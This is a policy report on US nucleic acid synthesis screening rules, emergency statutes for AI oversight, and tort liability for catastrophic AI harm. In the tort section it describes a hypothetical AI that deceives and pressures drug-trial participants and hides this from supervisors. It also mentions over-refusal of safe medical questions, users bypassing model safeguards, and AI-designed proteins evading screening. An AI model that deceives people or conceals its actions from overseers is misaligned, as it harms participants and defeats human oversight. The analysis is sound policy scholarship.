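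The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the framework a significant step forward and estimated that the federal government funds 75% of US life sciences research. Because the estimate is for research rather than DNA orders, it only roughly indicates how much of the market the rule would have covered.

According to the center's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, suppliers' duties were to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which also led to the 2026 ban on dangerous virus research. The order gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the replacement took 18 months.

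In the meantime, suppliers had reason to wonder which rules applied. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. ChinaTalk said the administration had scrapped it. But Ram (2026), writing for lawyers on 2 October, treated the framework's next deadline as still in force and warned that companies had eleven days to meet it.

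### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from "Adherent Suppliers". The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, and it will take full effect in October 2027.

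To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 bases or more through an approved screener, the software or service that makes the comparison. It must also confirm who its customers are, report any flagged order to the authorities, and keep its records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, will write the screening standards and test screeners against them. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that HHS and the Department of Agriculture will publish the list of qualifying suppliers.

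*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Washington security organization NTI, gives the fullest account of how the new policy differs from the 2024 framework. NIST will maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. It will also test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks, whereas the 2024 framework let them declare their own compliance. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

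| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Condition of federal funding | Condition of federal funding, with set penalties |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 bases | 200 bases, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 bases |
| Who checks the suppliers | Nobody | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST tests them; HHS lists those that qualify |
| Benchtop machines | Not covered | Rules on selling them | The machine must get approval for each job |

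The policy's most ambitious part is its rule for benchtop synthesizers. A laboratory with its own synthesizer does not need to order DNA, so a check on orders would miss it. A new machine must therefore run only jobs that an approved screener has authorized. Laboratories can use a machine offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

The penalties, which include up to five years without funding and suits under the False Claims Act, resemble those in the ban on dangerous virus research. NTI points out that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to control DNA purchases centrally, for example by blocking unlisted suppliers in their purchasing software.

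A lack of money could delay all of this, because NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by *Science*, says that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. If NIST has not approved enough screeners by the deadline, agencies will have to either postpone the rule, which they would almost certainly do, or stop their own scientists from buying DNA.

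### From resemblance to function

Screening under the 2010 guidance checked whether an order looked like part of a listed pathogen. Software can do this fairly easily, but resemblance is an imperfect guide to danger. The anthrax bacterium shares many genes for basic cell functions with harmless soil bacteria, so a close match may not indicate a threat. Software that looks only for listed organisms would also miss a gene for a potent toxin if it came from an unlisted microbe.

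The 2024 framework therefore set a second stage for 13 October 2026. From then on, Ram wrote, suppliers would have to catch sequences "that are dangerous because of what they do". They would have to flag genes known to help cause disease or produce a toxin, even if the genes did not come from a listed organism. The government had promised guidance on how to do this before the deadline, but had not published it with eleven days left. The November policy replaced the framework three weeks after the deadline and gave NIST the job of defining sequences of concern.

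There are two ways to judge a sequence's function. NIST could list genes that experiments have already tied to disease, wherever they occur. A company can apply such a list consistently and an auditor can check the result, but the list will always lag behind research. Alternatively, software could predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. Gammack wants screening to move toward prediction because AI can help design sequences that look less and less like anything in nature. But prediction is much harder, since what a gene does often depends on the organism around it. Uncertain predictions will also cause more harmless orders to be flagged, and a specialist must review each one.

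In October 2025 *Science* published a study in which some AI-redesigned proteins got past screening software in computer tests. According to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study was published. The article concludes that screening software needs continual maintenance and that someone has to pay for it. The quick repair is encouraging, but it depended on researchers warning the companies first.

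Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity projects, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the second target applies to suppliers that screen, and the industry just meets both, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would face a working check 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A determined buyer would instead look for a supplier that might let an order through, so Monrad, Janika and Tessa also want to keep it hard for outsiders to identify such suppliers (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

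They write that technical advances have already made it unsafe to rely only on screening gene-length orders. Screening might one day become less robust than they had hoped, and in that case they would be willing to stop prioritizing it.

### Buyers and machines outside the policy

The November policy does not bind companies or individuals who receive no federal money. NTI notes that it encourages suppliers to screen all orders but does not provide a way to enforce this.

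A supplier with both grant-funded and privately funded customers may well screen everyone, because running two systems is inconvenient and privately funded buyers may later win grants. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told *Science* that he hoped companies would do this. But a supplier that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. A dangerous buyer might seek out such a supplier even if its market share is small.

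Esvelt also worried that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole. The policy partly addresses this by having suppliers check sequences as short as 50 bases, which gives each a better chance of recognizing its piece. Screeners also report to federal authorities, who may notice several suspicious orders from the same person, but only if at least one supplier flags something. No system yet lets rival suppliers compare their unflagged orders, and customers would probably object to one because a drug company's DNA orders can reveal what it is working on.

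The new rules for benchtop synthesizers apply only to new machines, and laboratories already own many older ones. According to 王, Gronvall observed that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. The gap should shrink slowly as old machines wear out. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

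Gronvall's broader criticism is that screening leaves other routes to a dangerous pathogen open, because scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She still thinks screening is necessary, but would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. The two are hard to compare because DNA suppliers and their customers pay for most screening, while taxpayers would pay for much of the preparedness she wants.

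### Why DNA makers ask for regulation

Many DNA makers want Congress to make screening compulsory. Gammack calls the consortium's protocol "largely an honor system." Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it can take sales from one that doesn't. A compulsory rule would impose the same burdens on both.

The threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to make DNA companies screen orders more carefully. A small company could pay almost none of the damages from a pandemic, so by Shavell's argument about judgment-proof firms (those unable to pay what they would owe), liability gives it little reason to spend more on screening.

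Self-interest may partly explain the industry's support. Companies that already screen would gain if the law raised their rivals' costs, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, among the risks of a screening law. But the companies are also asking for audits and penalties that would apply to themselves, and people with no commercial interest agree with them. The signers of FAI's June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, include Nobel laureates, national security specialists, DNA manufacturers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The AI executives have their own interest in such a law, since DNA companies rather than AI developers would bear most of the cost.

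Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA makers to screen both orders and customers. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), NIST would also run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and the executive branch would review all its biosecurity powers, plan how to fill the gaps and begin carrying out the plan under existing law.

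The bill would cover every supplier that sells to US customers, regardless of who funds the buyer, and would check compliance through audits and mock attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A later president could rewrite the November policy but could not rewrite the bill once it became law.

A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Neither bill had passed by 12 November, and both will lapse if they are still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. It proposes that the Commerce Department issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years, which would partly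 answer the old objection that regulation cannot keep up with the science.

### California, Europe and foreign suppliers

California's Assembly Bill 1864 sought similar screening requirements within the state. Gammack credits California for acting but argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid, because a buyer can order from a supplier elsewhere. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* warns that extra California requirements may apply to federally funded scientists in the University of California and California State University systems, and to companies that sell to them.

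The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the European Union to check sequences and customers, regardless of who funded the research. This is closer to S. 3741 than to the November policy. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it can take effect. The United Kingdom issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, as the United States had in 2010, but the British guidance also covers benchtop machines. Hopkins lists New Zealand among the countries taking similar steps.

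None of these measures binds a supplier in China that sells only to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk says China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers and warns that buyers could send their orders to whichever country has the laxest rules. It suggests adding DNA screening to the planned US–China talks on AI, because neither government has a strong reason to oppose it.

Hopkins expects the American market to lead some foreign companies to screen their orders without a treaty. A foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded US laboratories has to meet the November policy's terms, and once it has paid for screening it may as well screen its other orders. This argument is plausible for large exporters but much weaker for a small supplier with no American customers. A privately funded American buyer can still order from that supplier without breaking the policy. S. 3741 would apply US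 screening rules to any supplier that accepted such an order, but US officials would have trouble punishing a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

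## Emergency statutes as a basis for AI oversight, 2023–2026

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, tied research grants to DNA screening and required AI developers to report on the models they were training. Congress had passed no AI law giving him the power to require these reports, so he used the Defense Production Act of 1950. He based a related plan to check the identities of cloud customers on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the usual legal basis for US sanctions.

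In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, published a memorandum titled *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. In it, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined whether the government could track and license the most capable models under existing laws. They concluded that it could not, but that several old statutes could be used for part of the task.

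### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War to direct industry towards military needs. The act originally allowed the government to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining powers concern federal orders, subsidies and information.

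Under the priority power, the government can mark a contract as urgent, and the company must fill it before its other orders, as General Motors did with ventilators in 2020. In a crisis, the government could use this power to make a cloud company serve federal researchers first. It is less clear whether the government can make a company supply something it does not normally provide. That question became more pressing in 2026, when the Trump administration threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic.

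The allocation power lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to use the Act's priority and allocation powers to create a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips to developers that met its safety requirements, or order developers that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of building dangerous models. They call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act, and no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

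The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips might pass that test. A trained model probably would not, because copying it costs almost nothing.

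The Act also lets the government offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production, and the government can attach safety conditions to them. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use such an agreement to share warnings, adopt common safety standards or limit how fast they scale up training, although a developer that wanted to move faster could decline to join.

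### Reports on training runs

Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to carry out the Act. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. Its last survey of the US AI industry was in 1994.

Executive Order 14110 applied the survey power to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, because a much smaller specialized model might help someone design a toxin or a virus. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the general threshold works out as follows:

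10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

A developer with 20,000 chips would need nearly five months to reach the general threshold. Reaching the biological threshold would take about a month with 100 chips, a number that a well-funded start-up could afford. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, used about ten times as much computing as the biological threshold.

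Developers had to report on their training runs, who held the model's weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. But the order did not require a model to pass any test, so a company could report that its model had helped testers plan a biological attack and still release it.

Some Republican officials, libertarian commentators and technology lobbyists argued that the Act was meant to increase production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought both arguments weak. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and Congress has expanded the Act's definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. They also argued that safety testing is as much a part of making a product as moulding its parts. That answers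 an objection to reporting requirements well, but it would be less convincing if the government used the Act to forbid a model, because asking how a company makes a product is very different from stopping the company from making it.

Bullock and colleagues were more troubled that the reports would continue indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had described an industry at one moment. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected even to such surveys in peacetime, saying they would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

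In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter whether they planned, in the next six months, to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. Companies with such plans would have had 30 days to answer detailed questions about safety and security. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court had ruled on the reporting demand. Section 705 remained, so a later president could use it to ask for similar reports.

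### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Before using the 1977 Act, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president can then investigate, regulate or block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. For example, the president might stop a California developer from selling a bank in Dubai access to its model, but not from selling the same access to a bank in Ohio.

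In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report transactions that might let a foreign customer train a model useful for cyberattacks. Bullock and colleagues thought the rule could stop foreign buyers from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power.

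President Obama declared the underlying emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015. The rule was not final when Biden left office. Revoking Biden's order ended the instruction to collect reports on AI training, but the identity checks were also based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which remained in force.

The Act has an exemption called the Berman Amendment, which Representative Howard Berman sponsored in 1988. A president cannot use the Act to regulate or prohibit the import or export of information or informational materials, such as books and films. In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to any format or means of transmission. Two federal judges relied partly on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress passed a law specifically about TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

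It is unclear whether a model's weights count as informational materials, since they are information in the everyday sense but almost nobody reads them. The answers a model gives to foreign subscribers are often ordinary text, so they look much more like protected information. A president might therefore find it easier to use the Act to stop a developer from sending weights abroad than from offering a chatbot there.

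### The tariff ruling

In early 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on imports from almost every US trading partner. No president had used it for tariffs before. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*.

The case depended on whether the power to "regulate" imports included the power to impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this word normally covered taxation. The same clause contains eight other verbs, including "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", none of which lets the president raise money. The government argued that a president who could ban imports must also be able to take milder steps, such as taxing them. The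 majority replied that imposing tariffs was a different kind of power, not a lesser form of the power to ban imports.

Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before accepting that an old statute gives the executive a vast new power. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough, so the passages on the doctrine do not bind lower courts.

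Identity checks on foreign cloud customers probably fit within the Act even after the ruling. They resemble the powers the majority described, which let presidents punish foreign actors and control Americans engaged in foreign commerce. A fee on foreign sales of AI services, perhaps to pay for safety tests, would be much harder to defend.

A president who tried to license AI models under the Defense Production Act would face a challenge similar to the one in that ruling, although the ruling concerned a different law. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that the major questions doctrine applies only when the executive claims a power that is both new and transformative. A survey of AI companies would probably fall outside the doctrine because BIS has run surveys for decades. Rationing chips so that only approved developers could train models would be the kind of claim the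 doctrine is meant to block. Justices who reject the doctrine might still doubt that Congress would have hidden an AI licensing system in a law about production.

### The National Emergencies Act

The president can use the 1977 Act only after declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. That law requires the president to name the powers being used, publish the declaration and renew it every year. But it does not define an emergency, and renewal takes only a notice. President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran was still in force more than 45 years later.

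Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in an unrelated case that Congress could not overrule the executive that way. Since 1985 Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

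That leaves the courts as the main check, and they are usually reluctant to decide whether a real emergency exists. The majority in the tariff case decided only what the 1977 Act allowed. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions during the appeal, so importers kept paying while they waited. An AI developer under an unlawful order could wait as long for relief, and a year is a very long time in the AI industry.

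### Public health powers

In an outbreak, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can declare a public health emergency for 90 days and renew it, which frees money and lets officials relax some rules. Separately, the Public Health Service Act allows the department to make rules against the spread of disease between states or from abroad. These can include inspection, disinfection and the destruction of contaminated animals and articles.

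During the Covid pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used this law to stop landlords from evicting tenants. In 2021 the Supreme Court let a lower court's decision against the eviction ban take effect, reasoning that a law listing measures such as fumigation and pest control was a poor basis for power over rented housing. The department could therefore make a strong case for destroying infected samples in a leaking laboratory. Its case for ordering a DNA company to screen its customers before anyone was ill would be weaker, and its case for shutting down an AI model that gives advice on viruses would be weaker still.

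State and local officials may have more practical power over a dangerous building. At the unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, local authorities obtained court warrants and destroyed the mice and biological samples.

### What the old laws can do

Bullock and colleagues assessed each statute as a way to track or license AI hardware, model training and model release. Their analysis suggests roughly the following answers for four tasks a government might want to carry out.

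| Power | Reporting | Security standards | Licensing | Stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act surveys | Yes | Can ask about security but not require it | No | No |
| Defense Production Act priorities and allocation | No | Untested, as a condition of getting chips | Untested, by rationing chips | Untested, by ordering other work first |
| Federal contracts and subsidies | As a condition of the money | As a condition of the money | Only for those who take the money | By withholding money |
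| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | On foreign transactions | As a condition of foreign transactions | For foreign transactions, unless exempt | Abroad only, unless exempt |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 606(c) | No | No | No | Possibly, by closing computers in an emergency |

Reporting has the firmest legal basis. The largest gap is the lack of a clear power to stop a model running in a US data centre for US customers. The closest match may be section 606(c), which lets the president close or take over certain electronic devices in a national emergency. But Congress wrote it for radio stations, and a court would have to accept that a data centre is the kind of device Congress meant. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to use the section for AI.

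### Speed, reversal and abuse

The best argument for using old statutes is that they are available immediately. By 29 January 2024, 91 days after Biden signed his order, the Commerce Department said it was requiring AI safety reports. Congress could hardly have passed a new reporting law in that time. Reports are also a sensible first step because they cost developers fairly little and could help legislators decide what a permanent law should cover.

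The informal survey was quick, but BIS took more than ten months to propose a reporting rule and did not finish it before Biden left office. Trump could cancel the reporting demand in a day because it rested on an executive order.

The statutes are also poorly suited to AI oversight. Officials could use the survey power to learn that a developer had left its model weights badly protected, but not to make the developer improve its security. If they need more authority, they must read another statute broadly, and the tariff case shows that such a reading can fail after companies have spent a year complying with it.

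A power that can be stretched to cover many purposes is also easy to abuse. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes Trump as using the tariffs in practice to pressure other countries over foreign policy. The Biden administration used Defense Production Act money for clean energy, and in April 2026 Trump declared natural gas infrastructure essential to national defence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the latest beneficiary is a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for subsidizing favoured industries.

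A president would use the same broad idea of national defence to justify paying for a pipeline or shutting down a company's AI model, although a shutdown is much more coercive. The president could also use it against a developer that had criticized the administration. A statute written for AI could at least specify the danger that officials must show and give the company a prompt hearing. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill, would create emergency orders of this kind for AI.

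### Renewing the Defense Production Act

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have lasted only a few months each. The Act lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, February 2026 update).

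Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes the law extended. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft text, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the new expiry date at 11 December 2026.

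If the Act lapses again, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, although they could arguably still place urgent orders under some existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The survey power would also lapse, but the power to approve voluntary agreements would continue because Congress exempted it from the expiry date.

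None of these extensions rewrote the Act for AI. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would make larger changes and renew the Act until September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The bill would limit the priority power to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would rule out some casual uses, but a president who wanted to give an AI company orders could still declare a national emergency alone.

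## Tort doctrine and proposals for catastrophic AI harm, 2023–2025

Tort law, which lets injured people sue, already applies to AI developers without any government decision, whereas emergency statutes have no effect until a president uses them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law could help fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks existing tort law would fail against a catastrophe, but that lawmakers and judges could change it enough to make it the main way of governing AI.

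### A lawsuit after an attack

Suppose a man with little scientific training uses an AI model to help him make a toxin, and kills 300 people with it. He might have subscribed to the developer's service and bypassed the model's safeguards, or used a stolen copy of the model's weights. He has no money, so the victims' families sue the developer.

In 2024 the research institute RAND published the guide *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. It covers negligence, products liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and public nuisance. It also considers two possible defences, free speech and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, concluded in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*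 (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort claim that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

To win a negligence claim, the families must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the deaths. They must also overcome the argument that the killer alone is responsible.

### Duty and breach

Everyone has a general duty to avoid carelessly causing physical harm, so duty is usually the easiest step. But a judge can rule that no duty exists for a whole class of cases if liability would be bad for society. Courts have decided, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, and some have protected gun makers from suits over shootings. A judge might fear that developers would withdraw useful features if they were liable for every crime a model assisted. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges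 may need to dismiss many such claims early, but calls complete immunity indefensible. He also argues that carelessly guarding a model's weights counts as negligence. The families could probably establish a duty in some states but not in others.

Breach would be harder to show. A jury would ask whether the developer took reasonable care, and courts treat failure to follow the industry's usual safety practices as strong evidence that it did not. But Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects that a developer that did the standard testing and safety training would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The families may also struggle to find out what the developer did. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI companies disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish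 liability after harm.

If a model does something that would be a crime for a person, or that clearly goes against its developer's intentions, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer from that alone that the developer breached its duty of care. This would help the families if the killer had tricked a model into giving answers that the developer had trained it to refuse. It would help less if a thief had removed the safeguards, because the model's behaviour would then be weak evidence of the developer's carelessness.

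The families might argue instead that the developer should never have released the model. Weil doubts that a court would consider this. He notes that when a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do sometimes judge the decision to act at all. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Plaintiffs would find it hard to prove the equivalent for an AI model that millions of people use safely.

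### Causation and the criminal's own act

The families must normally show that the attack would probably not have succeeded without the model. Suppose the man had a 20% chance of success on his own and a 30% chance with the model's help. Out of every 30 successful attacks with the model, 20 would have succeeded anyway, so the model probably did not cause this one. The claim would fail on the usual standard of proof, even though the model had raised his chance of success by half.

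The families must also show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the deaths. If the developer skipped some safety tests, they would have to show that the tests would have found the problem and led the developer to fix it. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims because nobody can trace how a model arrives at its answers. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax it when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court let the fact-finder infer that a mistaken drug overdose had caused the harm that followed, because the mistake had increased the risk of that kind of harm. A court that applied this rule could let the families' case reach a jury, but not every court would apply it.

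The evidence available to victims' families depends partly on how the killer accessed the model. If he used the developer's service, its records may show what he asked. If he ran the weights on his own machines, the families may never learn which model he used. Ramakrishnan warns that this difficulty in tracing harm gives developers a reason to publish their weights, even when doing so is more dangerous.

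The developer will also argue that the killer's crime was an intervening cause, an event that breaks the causal link between the developer's conduct and the deaths. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend towards accepting this defence only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. AI companies would find it difficult to claim this, because they have publicly warned of such attacks. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

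Those warnings give developers an incentive not to look for dangers, since any they write down become evidence for a future plaintiff, and a developer that has not looked can more easily claim ignorance. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious fault in tort law, because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

A company may not be liable for a crime even if it was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges can stretch foreseeability to reach the result they think fair, and sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be enormous. States have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and they could disagree about AI for the same reasons.

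### Products liability and abnormally dangerous activities

Two other claims might spare the families from proving carelessness. The first is products liability, which covers defective goods. Some states ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, a test close to negligence. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. But courts have usually treated software as a product only when it is part of a physical object, and Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly settled the question. The claim would probably fail if a thief had taken the weights, because the developer never sold them.

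The second is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that training and deploying powerful systems that nobody fully understands fits this description. His argument about the degree of danger is good, but courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them. They reason that the danger of a gun comes from its misuse, not its sale. Ramakrishnan adds that the activity will look more common as more companies build such models. The families would therefore probably lose this claim if the killer had been an ordinary subscriber.

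They might do better if the weights had been stolen, because the developer would still have been storing them. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court applied strict liability to the storage of explosives that thieves had deliberately set off. But those explosives blew up where they were stored, whereas a stolen model could be used to help with an attack months later and far away.

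### Weil's proposal

If the attack killed a million people instead of 300, winning the lawsuit would achieve little because the developer would be judgment-proof, unable to pay more than a small part of the damages. In his law review article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which he was to present much the same plan.

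Weil's proposal has three main parts. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from advanced systems. They would also have to buy liability insurance, and the required coverage would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. When a system caused harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Judges normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either.

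His main example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

Ramakrishnan objects most directly to strict liability. AI models benefit many people who pay the developer nothing, and he argues that a developer that must pay for every harm but cannot charge for every benefit will hold back too much. For example, a model might refuse to explain safe doses of a common medicine because a few users could use the answer to hurt themselves. Weil would address this by subsidizing the benefits, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons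 for refusing that particular question. His objection is strong against strict liability for everything a model does, but weaker against a rule limited to a few extreme dangers, where society loses much less from a refusal.

### How the punitive damages would work

Suppose a system has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm that nobody could ever pay for:

$10 trillion ÷ 100,000 = $100 million of expected harm

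Suppose it also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident of a related kind, for which victims could sue. For the developer to face the whole $100 million when it decides whether to deploy the system, the punitive damages for that accident must be a hundred times as large:

$100 million ÷ (1/100) = $10 billion

The developer then has a 1-in-100 chance of paying $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. The award must rise as the accident becomes less likely.

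| Chance of the smaller accident | Accidents expected for each catastrophe | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $1 trillion |

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system injures 100 people in a drug trial. Weil supposes that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion of expected harm. He would therefore award each victim $20 million on top of $100,000 for their injuries. This calculation leaves out the probability of the injuries, so the amount is right only if they were certain to happen. If their chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for the catastrophic risk, and the total award for that risk should have been $20 billion. The article would send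 part of such awards to an AI safety fund instead of to the victims.

### Adjusting for shared precautions

In Daniel Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil also says that an accident should carry more of the punitive damages if costly measures to avoid it would reduce the risk of catastrophe too.

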